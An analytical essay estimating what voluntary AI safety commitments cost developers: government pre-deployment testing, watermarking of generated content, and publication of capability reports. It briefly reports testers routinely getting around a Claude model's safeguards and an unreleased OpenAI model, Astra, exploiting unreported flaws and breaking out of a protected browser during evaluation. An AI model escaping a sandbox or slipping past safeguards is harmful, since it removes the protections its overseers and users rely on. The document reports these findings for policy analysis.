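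Besides the product that customers will use, the institute also asks for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It wants to be able to switch off other safeguards and to fine-tune the model, or train it further for a particular task. It asks for this access because refusals can hide what a model is able to do, and a determined criminal may find a way around them. The developer therefore has to prepare and guard a version that it would never sell. The promise not to keep logs makes guarding it harder, because the company cannot watch how testers use its least restricted model.

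The institute also asks for the results of the company's own evaluations and for regular technical discussions with the employees who know the model best. Those employees are likely to be busiest just before a launch. A few meetings would appear in the company's accounts as a small expense, but they could delay the release if they take an engineer away from a problem that is holding it up.

To protect the companies' secrets, the institute gives each company and each pre-deployment test a code name, restricts information to named groups, and pays for regular attempts to break into its own systems. These measures reduce the chance of a leak, but each additional organisation with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another possible target.

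The institute tries to save time by designing and reviewing its experiments before the model arrives. It has also considered doing most of the work on "proxy" models, earlier versions that resemble the final one. This could remove much of the delay, but nobody knows exactly how similar a proxy must be for its results to apply to the product. If a developer offers an early version instead of the finished model, testing is less likely to delay the launch but may miss something.

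AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are even harder to test. According to AmericaTeVe's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story, there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor says in the story that an agent can book the right flight and still make an enormous mistake in the process, and that testers will notice it only if they examine every step. That gives them much more material to check than a list of questions and answers.

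Some American tests also involve classified information. In October 2024 the Biden administration told its institute to work with the National Security Agency (NSA) on classified evaluations. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 requires federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. A model's result on the benchmark determines whether it qualifies for a special period of government access. If the threshold is also secret, a company may not know until late in development whether to plan for that period.

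### What a week of delay costs

A developer can estimate the cost of staff time fairly easily, but the cost of delay depends on what the new model would have earned. An unconfirmed press report in August 2026 put Anthropic's revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at more than $65 billion, or $1.25 billion a week.

A company doesn't lose all of that when it postpones a launch, because customers go on paying for its existing models. Suppose that the new model would add 5 per cent to revenue, a figure invented for this example. A week's delay then costs 5 per cent of $1.25 billion, or about $62 million. For other periods:

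```
revenue lost = days of delay × (annual revenue × share added by the new model) ÷ 365
```

With the same figures, each day of delay costs about $8.9 million. The delay may be shorter than the government's test because a company usually has its own tests to finish. The last column below assumes that the company's tests would take 14 days anyway and that the government can test at the same time.

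| Length of government test | Revenue lost if every day delays the launch | Revenue lost if the first 14 days overlap with the company's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $62 million | 0 |
| 14 days | $125 million | 0 |
| 30 days | $267 million | $142 million |
| 90 days | $801 million | $677 million |

A two-week test can thus cost $125 million or nothing, depending on when the developer hands over the model. That gives companies a strong reason to provide access early and to resist any rule that the test can't begin until the model is finished.

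The actual loss of profit is probably smaller than the table shows, since a company that sells less also spends less on computing. Some revenue may also be delayed rather than lost, if the new model stays on sale for an extra week at the end of its life. But the calculation leaves out competition. If a rival releases a better model during the wait, some customers may leave and not return, which could cost the company more than everything in the table.

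An earlier draft of the June order asked for up to 90 days of access, and the final text reduced this to 30. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls this the most significant change in the final version and a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. Based on the figures above, the change saves a company over $500 million per model if every day of access delays the launch.

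The 30 days are a maximum, and they apply only to models that meet the classified threshold and whose developers choose to take part. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch. The period also comes before a developer shares the model with "trusted partners", who may be a small group. Anthropic had released its Mythos model to roughly 50 organisations in April and announced an expansion to about 200 on the day of the order. Waiting a month before such a limited release would delay far less revenue than waiting a month before a general launch.

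### How the cost moved after signing

The administration behind the 2024 agreements favored testing but had no power to require it. By 2026, companies had to consider that the government might make it mandatory. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order in the spring, and that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. The final order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or clearance.

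A credible threat of compulsion raises the cost of the baseline and so lowers the effective cost of agreeing to a test, as with any pledge that anticipates a law. The Decoder questions how willing the companies' cooperation is, given the administration's treatment of Anthropic. The Department of Defense had labelled the company a supply chain risk, barring defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued to overturn the decision.

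That dispute also shows why access might seem riskier to companies than it did in 2024. Under the order, participating developers work with the government to select the trusted partners, but the order gives no criteria for the choice. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the government could use such powers against a company that was in conflict with it. Even if nobody misuses a test result, a company's lawyers may advise sharing less because they think misuse is possible.

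The testing agency has also changed. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. That month CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, cited two former officials who said that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The agency had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

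This could raise or lower the cost to a company. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. If so, a bad result would do a company less harm than before. The end of publication also protects developers from embarrassing headlines. But a company that has fallen out with the White House must now assume that its opponents there may see what testers find in its unreleased models. Two companies that signed similar agreements could therefore face very different risks, depending more on politics than on how dangerous their models were.

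CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A small agency may work slowly, which would lengthen delays, or it may run quick and shallow tests, which would make access less burdensome for companies but also less useful. Outsiders can't easily find out which is happening. The White House's testing framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so they could not work out the least a company could do to comply with it.

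### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could, in principle, see much more than a government agency that receives a nearly finished model. The evaluator might follow training and watch how the company uses a model internally, months before any launch. The pledge could therefore give outsiders deeper access than anything the companies had agreed with Britain or CAISI.

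Independent evaluation could be quite shallow, and its cost to a company depends on who chooses the evaluators, what they can see and whether they may publish findings the company dislikes. Two months after the pledges, the Associated Press reported that Amodei and Altman had been promoting the work of independent evaluation firms, but that the companies could still limit the firms' access or do without their assessments. If so, the companies can keep the cost low by ending or narrowing an arrangement when it becomes uncomfortable. A government agency also has little power to compel access, but at least the company does not hire it.

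In AmericaTeVe's version of the story, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role remains for government tests if companies hire their own evaluators. Embedded evaluators could make a government test faster by preparing material for it. But a company could also use them as a reason to refuse a longer government test, and the September pledges would then make the older promise less demanding. If Anthropic and OpenAI give government testers less time once their own evaluators are at work, that would be a fair sign that the pledges are having this effect.

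### What the companies get in return

Effective cost should count what a company gains from a promise as well as what it gives up. Developers receive free work from people they would struggle to hire. UK AISI lists more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year, and its officials have national security knowledge that no private firm can buy. In Perrigo's profile *Jade Leung*, the institute's chief technology officer called it "the best single place that you could go to" for evaluations across a range of frontier risks.

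The findings can be valuable to developers. In a joint test of a version of Claude, the British and American institutes found that testers could "routinely" get around its safeguards. Anthropic would surely prefer to learn of this weakness from a government than from a criminal exploiting it. TIME observes that the British institute can look like a taxpayer-funded helper to companies worth billions. Developers don't get a certificate of safety because, according to Irving, the science is too weak to rule out all risks. But they can mention the tests in their launch documents, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

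Companies that cooperate may also gain political goodwill, which is harder to value but could give them more influence over later rules. OpenAI has gone further, calling for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models and asking policymakers to give the agency more money and support. It would be unlikely to do this if it found the tests a heavy burden. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI has both genuine safety concerns and a commercial motive, since compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. OpenAI may therefore expect testing to be less of a burden for it than for its competitors. However, calling for a law requires little of OpenAI while Congress has not passed one.

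The earlier figures suggest that free expertise would not make up for a long delay. The British institute's whole annual budget is about $80 million, roughly the cost of nine days of delay in the example above. Even if the institute spent all of it on one company's model, and the company valued the help at what it cost to provide, a month's delay would still cost much more. If a test fits into the weeks a developer needs for its own checks, however, the help may well be worth more to the company than the test costs it.

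## Watermarking generated content

The White House signatories that make images or sound scored 83.9 per cent on the promise to mark what they generate. The score is probably higher because the promise covers only "audio or visual content", not text, the main output of ChatGPT and Claude. The promise, as quoted by WilmerHale, also lets companies choose "robust provenance, watermarking, or both". In The Star's *Tech titans promise watermarks to expose AI creations* (2023), a White House official said there was "technical work to be done" but confirmed that the pledge "applies to audio and visual content".

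The White House also described the commitment more broadly. The version quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review covers mechanisms "to ensure that users know when content is AI generated", without limiting them to audio and visual content. OpenAI did not break the commitment as worded when it built a watermark for ChatGPT's text and withheld it, though someone who knew only the broader version could conclude that it did. The omission of text still mattered, because watermarking text can cost a company far more than watermarking images, for reasons that have little to do with computing.

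### How the marks work

Provenance data is a record that accompanies a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the main open standard for it. When a generator makes an image, it writes a record of the image's origin into the file's metadata and signs the record with a cryptographic key. Other software can then check who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it. Camera manufacturers and photo-editing programs use the same standard, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The record can hold a lot of detail, but it is separate from the picture, so taking a screenshot or uploading the file can remove it.

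A watermark is part of the content. Google's SynthID changes the pixels of an image in a pattern too faint to see, and a detector can often find the pattern after someone has resized the image or taken a screenshot. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company puts both a watermark and signed metadata on its images because the watermark survives such changes better and the metadata holds more information.

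A text watermark has to lie in the choice of words, since text has no pixels to alter. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes a well-known method in which a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into favoured words and the rest. The model is then slightly more likely to choose favoured words. In the simplest case each group is half the vocabulary, and the division changes with every word, so a reader without the key sees ordinary prose.

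Someone who has the key can count the favoured words. In text without the watermark, each word has an even chance of falling in the favoured half, so a passage of 200 words should contain about 100 of them. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count usually strays from 100, is √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7. Suppose that the passage contains 130:

```
z = (130 − 100) ÷ √50 ≈ 4.2
```

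The count is 4.2 standard deviations above the number expected by chance. Only about one in 75,000 unmarked passages would reach 130. The test becomes much stronger as the passage gets longer, even if the model's preference for the secret half stays the same.

| Words | Favoured words (65%) | z | How often chance alone would do this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 1.9 | 1 in 25 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | 1 in 570 |
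| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |

The watermark also needs words that the model can choose freely. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one good continuation, whichever half of the vocabulary it falls in. If a passage of 200 words is so constrained that only 110 come from the favoured half, z is 1.4, and unmarked text would have at least that many about 1 time in 11. Word choice is often this constrained in computer code and short factual answers.

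Whoever runs the detector sets the z-score above which it flags a text as watermarked. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, a detector that checks a million essays written by people will wrongly flag about 10,000 of them. A higher threshold reduces these errors but misses more watermarked text.

### What it costs to add a mark

Watermarking needs almost no extra computing. The model already picks each word at random from the plausible candidates, and the key only replaces the source of the randomness. Anthropic says that its watermark adds no tokens (the units of text for which customers pay), barely affects speed and doesn't change the price of serving the model. According to ITC.ua's *OpenAI додає нові водяні знаки до зображень DALL-E 3*, OpenAI said in 2024 that adding C2PA records to images had a negligible effect on waiting times and none on quality, although some files became slightly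 larger. A company also has to guard the keys and build a detector, which is a modest job for a large developer.

A watermark could still drive customers away if it made the writing worse. Nemecek and colleagues tested this with the public version of SynthID-Text, Google's watermark for text, on two models whose weights anyone can download. SynthID-Text draws several candidate words from the model's usual probabilities and picks one through a tournament based on secret scores. For each of 500 questions, the researchers generated one watermarked answer and one unmarked answer from the same random seed. They also generated a second unmarked answer from a different seed to measure how much two ordinary answers vary.

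On prose, the watermark made no more difference than the change of seed. A standard measure of the text's predictability changed by 0.3 per cent for each model, and an AI judge preferred the watermarked answers about half the time. On 364 programming problems, one model solved 61.8 per cent with the watermark and 61.4 per cent without it. The other fell from 63.8 to 60.7 per cent with the watermark, a small but real loss. The detector did little better than chance on the code, so the watermark was more likely to go undetected than to break a program.

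These tests do not cover the systems that customers use. Neither Google nor Anthropic has released matched samples with and without the watermark, so outsiders can't check the companies' assurances about quality. The published evidence still suggests that watermarking reduces quality only slightly, at least for prose. A bigger risk for a company is losing customers who like the answers but do not want anyone to know that a machine wrote them.

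### OpenAI waited and Google went ahead

In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had debated a text watermark for about two years and that the watermark had been ready for about a year. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," said a person familiar with the project, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reports that internal documents described the method as "99.9% effective".

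The documents also described two surveys. One, which OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, found that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one (Willison, 2024). In the other, almost 30 per cent of ChatGPT's users said they would use it less if OpenAI introduced the watermark. The public would gain from detection, but OpenAI could lose business from the users who objected.

OpenAI gave other reasons in public. It said the watermark was accurate and survived small changes, but that determined users could get round it. It also worried that detection would stigmatise people who rely on AI to write in a second language, and that even a low error rate would lead to many false accusations at ChatGPT's scale. These objections are serious, and OpenAI might have held the watermark back even if no user had threatened to leave. The survey is also weak evidence of lost sales, since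 people often keep using a product as before after saying they will use it less. OpenAI's employees were divided, and there is no public evidence of how much the survey influenced the decision.

Google introduced SynthID-Text in Gemini the same year. Google DeepMind presented it in *Nature* as a way to identify synthetic text and limit its misuse, and reported a live trial on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. The company served marked answers to some users and unmarked answers to others, and found no significant difference in how often the two groups clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Google ran the trial itself and published only aggregate results. It also used a setting that leaves the odds of each word unchanged within any single answer, so the design should produce equal ratings.

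Google's trial and OpenAI's survey measured different things, so the trial does not refute the survey. Google found that a watermark did not make people like an answer less. OpenAI asked people how they would react if their use of AI could be detected, which thumbs-up ratings don't measure. For example, a student may like a watermarked essay but still switch to another chatbot once the teacher has a detector.

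The two companies probably also had different amounts at stake. ChatGPT was OpenAI's main product, whereas Gemini was one of many at Google, which earned most of its money from advertising. Google also has its own uses for recognising generated material, in its search engine and on its video site. This explanation fits what the companies did, but neither has published figures that would confirm it.

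OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to its images in 2024, added Google's SynthID watermark to them in May 2026 and extended SynthID to audio in July. It announced a text watermark on 5 October 2026, which it said was "to comply with the EU AI Act".

| Company | When it began to mark text | Where | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2024 | Gemini's consumer products | To identify synthetic text and limit misuse |
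| Anthropic | August 2026, for new models | Worldwide, with no way for users to switch it off | EU law |
| OpenAI | October 2026, in stages | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; elsewhere, only for API customers who ask for it | EU law |

OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, strictly limits how much it reduces variety in the model's wording. This makes answers less repetitive but the watermark harder to detect, according to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026). ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026) reports that in some tests, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, OpenAI's detector found about 80 per cent of watermarked 200-token passages and 95 per cent of 400-token passages. It did much worse on mathematics. The "99.9%" figure from 2024 was given without a passage length or an error rate, so it is unclear whether the new method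 is weaker than the old one.

### When customers noticed

Anthropic's experience is the closest thing to a test of what OpenAI feared. In August 2026 the company disclosed that all new Claude models would watermark their text, using a version of the method Gemini had used for two years. Thousands of people argued about it online. Many said the watermark would ruin code or help Anthropic spy on them, and the business press reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions. A tool advertised as removing the watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, although its maker had published no evidence that it worked.

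The watermark itself can't explain the reaction, since Google's introduction of the same technique had attracted far less attention. Anthropic announced its version when a new law had already made marking a public issue, and many of its customers use Claude for professional writing and code. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a communications team that asks Claude only to tidy up or translate a press release and may find an AI signature on the result. Anthropic replies that a light proofread leaves too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected. But a translation does carry the watermark, since Claude chooses every word.

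Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many customers left or how many came back. The cancellations did cost the company money, but the amount could have been tiny compared with its revenue.

Anthropic also exposed itself to more of this cost than the law required. It applied the watermark worldwide, saying it did not yet have a durable way to limit watermarking by region. OpenAI began watermarking two months later, starting with the EU, and left the watermark off by default for developers. A customer who dislikes Claude's watermark therefore has more reason to switch to ChatGPT in the US than in the EU.

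A rough formula shows how much the conduct of rivals matters:

```
lost sales = annual sales × share from customers who object × share of their spending they move
```

A hypothetical company has sales of $1 billion, 30 per cent of them from customers who object to watermarked text. If those customers can easily find an unmarked chatbot and move a fifth of their spending to it, the company loses $60 million. If every good chatbot marks its text, they may move only a fiftieth, and the company loses $6 million. The watermark and its computing cost are the same in both cases. A company that marks its text before its competitors do faces the larger loss, so a shared promise could have made text marking cheaper for each signatory in 2023, provided that the others kept it.

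### Platforms that made no promise

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), the most systematic count of marking among image generators, examined 50 widely used systems. Only 19 (38 per cent) had adequate watermarking, and four (8 per cent) had adequate labels for deepfakes. The study dates from March 2025, before EU law required either, so the figures have probably risen since.

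The study's result is much lower than the 83.9 per cent for the White House signatories, but the pledge may not explain the difference. It covered the wider market, including small services with few engineers, and the large signatories might have marked more of their images even without a pledge.

After someone posts a marked image, the platform decides what happens to the mark. OpenAI warned in 2024 that most social media platforms often strip metadata from uploads, and said in 2026 that provenance "only works if it survives beyond the first platform". More than 6,000 members and affiliates had joined the C2PA effort by early 2026, though The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* describes adoption as uneven.

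Some platforms do display labels. *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026) reports that TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos, and that Meta adds an "AI Info" label on Facebook and Instagram when it detects a standard signal or a user discloses the use of AI. Neither company's account gives the number of generated posts that went unlabelled, so TikTok's 3 billion tags could cover nearly all of its generated videos or a small part of them. To find the share of generated posts that get labelled, researchers would need to upload marked files to each platform and count the labels that appear.

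To show a label, a platform has to preserve the metadata when it compresses a file, run detectors, find room on the screen and deal with users who dispute the result. It may also lose viewers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that engagement falls significantly once people know that media is AI-generated. TikTok never signed the White House commitments, but it would bear these costs if it honoured the marks of the companies that did. The effective cost of the pledge does not include these platform costs. Google and Meta both make generators and run platforms.

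Signatories also save money when platforms drop the marks, because customers have little reason to leave over a signal that never reaches an audience. Limits on text detectors have a similar effect. OpenAI at first allows only approved researchers and expert organisations to use its detector, and Claude's was still in private preview in early November, according to TIMEWELL (2026). OpenAI attributes the restriction partly to the detector's unreliability, which is a good reason not to give it to every teacher. But the restriction also gives students less reason to fear the watermark, so OpenAI has less reason to worry about their reaction.

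### When the law requires the mark

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of generative AI to mark images, audio, video and text in a form that machines can detect. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) confirms that this grace period is over. Businesses that publish deepfakes have a separate duty to disclose them. A platform that only hosts other people's uploads is generally neither a provider nor a publisher in this sense, so Article 50 does not by itself close the gap described above.

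Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. If such a company expected the mark to reduce its sales by a few tens of millions of euros, it would still have good reason to add it if it thought the authorities would enforce the rule.

California's AI Transparency Act is narrower. It requires developers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. Like the 2023 pledge, it leaves out text. An October 2025 amendment moved the start date for developers to 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, the amendment also requires large online platforms to tell users about any provenance data they detect, and bars them from knowingly stripping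 it where preserving it is feasible. Platforms will then have to do some of the work that the White House signatories could not do for them.

A voluntary pledge adds nothing where a law requires the same conduct, so what the 2023 pledge still adds now depends on the jurisdiction and the type of content.

| | Images, audio and video | Text |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The law requires a mark, so the pledge adds little or nothing | The law requires a mark; the pledge does not cover text |
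| California | The law requires a mark from large developers, so the pledge adds little or nothing | Neither the Act nor the pledge covers text |
| Places without a marking law | The pledge can still add something | The pledge does not cover text |

Even in places without a marking law, the pledge may add very little. A company that has built a mark for Europe may apply it everywhere because one system is simpler to run, as Anthropic did with text. The effects of the pledge and the law are hard to separate. OpenAI began adding C2PA records to its images in 2024, after the White House pledge but also in the year the EU adopted the AI Act, so it may have been preparing for the law as much as keeping its promise.

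The evidence about text is clearer. OpenAI had a working watermark by about August 2023 but did not use it on ChatGPT for three years. When it announced a release, it cited EU law and turned the watermark on by default only in the EU. Elsewhere, OpenAI's baseline is apparently still to leave ChatGPT's text unmarked, and a company's baseline is rarely this visible. A worldwide promise to the White House to mark text would have required a considerable change from OpenAI and a much smaller one from Google, which marked Gemini's text anyway.

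Alongside the duty, the EU has also created a voluntary Code of Practice on marking and labelling, which about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Signatories agree to mark text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words) and to forbid users from removing the watermark, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*. In return, they can rely on the Code's measures to show that they comply with Article 50, while a company that chooses another method has to prove that the method is good enough. Signing could therefore save a company money on lawyers and audits, even though it adds some duties.

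How far the law has raised the baseline depends on enforcement. Article 50 covers code as well as prose, but watermarks are hard to detect in code, so national authorities will find a missing mark on an image much more easily than one missing from a program. Nemecek and colleagues point out that companies don't disclose how much of their output they leave unmarked. If authorities rarely check the harder cases, a company can appear to comply while marking only the content that is easy to mark.

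## Publishing capability assessments

A developer usually publishes what it has learned about a model's abilities and dangers in a model card or system card. This looks easier than watermarking every chatbot answer. The developer has to test the model anyway to find out whether it works, and it wants customers to see the favorable results. Google told the OECD that running evaluations of frontier models is "a core component" of how it measures responsible AI. If so, Google would have run the tests without the commitment, and promising to publish them added little more than the work of writing them up.

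But only some results give a company a commercial reason to publish them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90 per cent of the cards described the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation measures. Many also mentioned safety evaluations, limitations and bias, but rarely in detail. Similarly, all the White House signatories reported capabilities, but few reported safety evaluations. A promise to publish is therefore likely to have more depth for results that do not help to sell the model.

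### What the companies promised at Seoul

Before the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google had already promised twice to publish capability assessments. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) traces the promise from the White House commitments of July 2023 through a G7 code of conduct that October to the Seoul text. The White House version gives the most detail about what a report should contain: safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial tests.

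Three passages in the Seoul text relate to publishing capability assessments. The companies affirm that they will publicly report what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses are appropriate. They promise "public transparency" about how they carry out their risk assessments and other safety measures. They also promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments and academics help assess the risks.

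The promise of public transparency has the two exceptions described earlier, for information that would increase risk and for commercial secrets. The first is easy to defend, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen could itself be dangerous. The promise ends by allowing secrecy only where the harm is "disproportionate to the societal benefit", but this limit could apply to both exceptions or only to the one for commercial secrets. If it applies only to commercial secrets, a company may withhold anything that increases risk even slightly.

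A company that uses an exception is still supposed to share the details with trusted bodies such as its home government, which for Google is the US government. The public can't easily check whether the company has done so.

Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for publishing assessments. Under a literal reading, a company could release a model in March, publish its assessment the following year and keep its promise. Most readers would expect the assessment at release, since that is when people start to use the model and need to know about its risks. The nominal cost of the promise depends heavily on which reading is right, because only a requirement to publish at release could delay a launch.

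### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The difference between these readings mattered in 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the most capable model available. The dates below come from TIME, Fortune and *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, an account by the campaign group PauseAI.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google makes the model public without a model card |
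| 2 April | 8 | A spokesperson tells Fortune that Google tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | 9 | Google's head of product for Gemini says there is no card because the release is "experimental" |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a short model card with a brief section on safety |
| 28 April | 34 | Google adds a 17-page document on specific evaluations and mentions outside testers without naming them |
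| Late June | About 90 | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| 29 August | 157 | Sixty UK parliamentarians accuse Google of breaking its promise, and Google names some of the testers |

Tulsee Doshi, the head of product, said that an experimental release lets the company collect feedback from a limited group and improve the model before its full launch, when it would publish the card. But Google had already opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users because it wanted to reach more people "asap", so the release does not seem to have been limited in practice.

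The day after the first card appeared, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that an AI governance expert had called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

In their letter, organised by PauseAI's British branch, the parliamentarians called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name the outside testers and say when they did their work. Meeting these requests would have removed most of the ambiguity in the promise.

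Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said its models go through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". It also told TIME that UK AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the one about checks would probably assume that UK AISI had tested the model before release.

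PauseAI makes two charges in its analysis. The first is that Google violated the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, because the first report came weeks late and did not mention external tests. This charge is weaker, because Google says it ran its own tests before release, and the commitment calls for considering external evaluations only "as appropriate". The second is that Google explicitly violated its promise to explain how outsiders are involved. This is more persuasive, because Fortune had asked Google directly in April whether government institutes had tested the model and got no answer. But that promise has no deadline either, and Google did eventually explain. Google had probably complied with the literal text by the end of August, but it had not complied in April if the promise was meant to inform people when they began using the model.

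Some of Google's rivals published less. At the time of the letter, xAI had released no safety report for Grok 4, which it had launched in July. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first card. OpenAI also declined to publish a report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because some other OpenAI systems did better on many benchmarks.

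Sixty parliamentarians sent a letter to Google but not to these companies. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the group was also concerned about the other cases but focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The penalty for breaking a pledge can thus depend on whether a company is based near its critics. It may also be greater for a company with a good reputation, which has more to lose. There is no public evidence that Google lost any customers because of the letter.

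### Writing, delay or disclosure

Google saved something by publishing late, but it is unclear what. Writing the report can't have been the main expense. If ten specialists, each costing $500,000 a year, spent a month on it, the total would be about $420,000.

Holding back the model until the report was ready could have cost far more. In the earlier example, based on a press estimate of Anthropic's revenue in 2026, each day of delay cost $8.9 million. At that rate, 22 days would cost about $196 million, several hundred times the cost of writing the report. Google's loss in 2025 may have been much smaller, since an experimental model with free users brings in little money at first. But Google was competing for users and developers, and its use of "asap" suggests that it cared about speed. A company can avoid most of the delay by writing the report while it tests the model. OpenAI had a safety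 report ready on the day it launched GPT-5.

Fear of disclosure explains less of the delay in publishing the results than of the delay in naming the testers. The published evaluations showed "significant" improvements in areas such as hacking, but Google concluded that the model was not yet dangerous, and a company has little reason to hide a result like that. Google took 157 days to name the testers, though it could have done so in one sentence without holding up any launch. It may have wanted to avoid admitting that UK AISI had not seen the model in advance. More innocently, it may have had confidentiality agreements with the testers.

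Another possibility is that Google had not finished its tests, although it said it had completed them before release. Transformer complained in April that without a report, nobody outside Google could tell whether the model made biological weapons easier to build. OpenAI and Anthropic were warning at the time that their own models might soon do so. If Google hadn't finished testing, it would have saved on testing as well as on the report, and the missing model card would have hidden this.

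Some delay can be reasonable, because a strict same-day deadline could make specialists rush their evaluations or neglect more important safety work in the weeks before a launch. But a company that wanted a month to publish could have said so when it signed, and outsiders could then have held it to that deadline.

The evidence points mostly to delay, with some reluctance to disclose who had tested the model. The publishing promise therefore resembles the promise of government access in that its cost depends largely on whether the work must finish before launch.

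### When a result triggers a rule

Google did not have to change anything about Gemini in response to its results. Publishing can cost a company much more when it has promised to act on what it finds.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and describes what the company will do when a model reaches them. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

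On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It announced the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Several developers had acted on similar doubts in 2025, adding safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A rule of this kind imposes a cost as soon as the company is uncertain, even if further tests later show that the model was harmless.

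Further tests of Astra strengthened the concern. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While taking this version, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

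On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first Critical model. OpenAI planned to release the model soon but to limit its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers at first, and later to defenders who joined an access programme. It warned other customers that its safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In November it was still restricting a cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

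OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of the expense. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the model work it monitored. The company also wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold.

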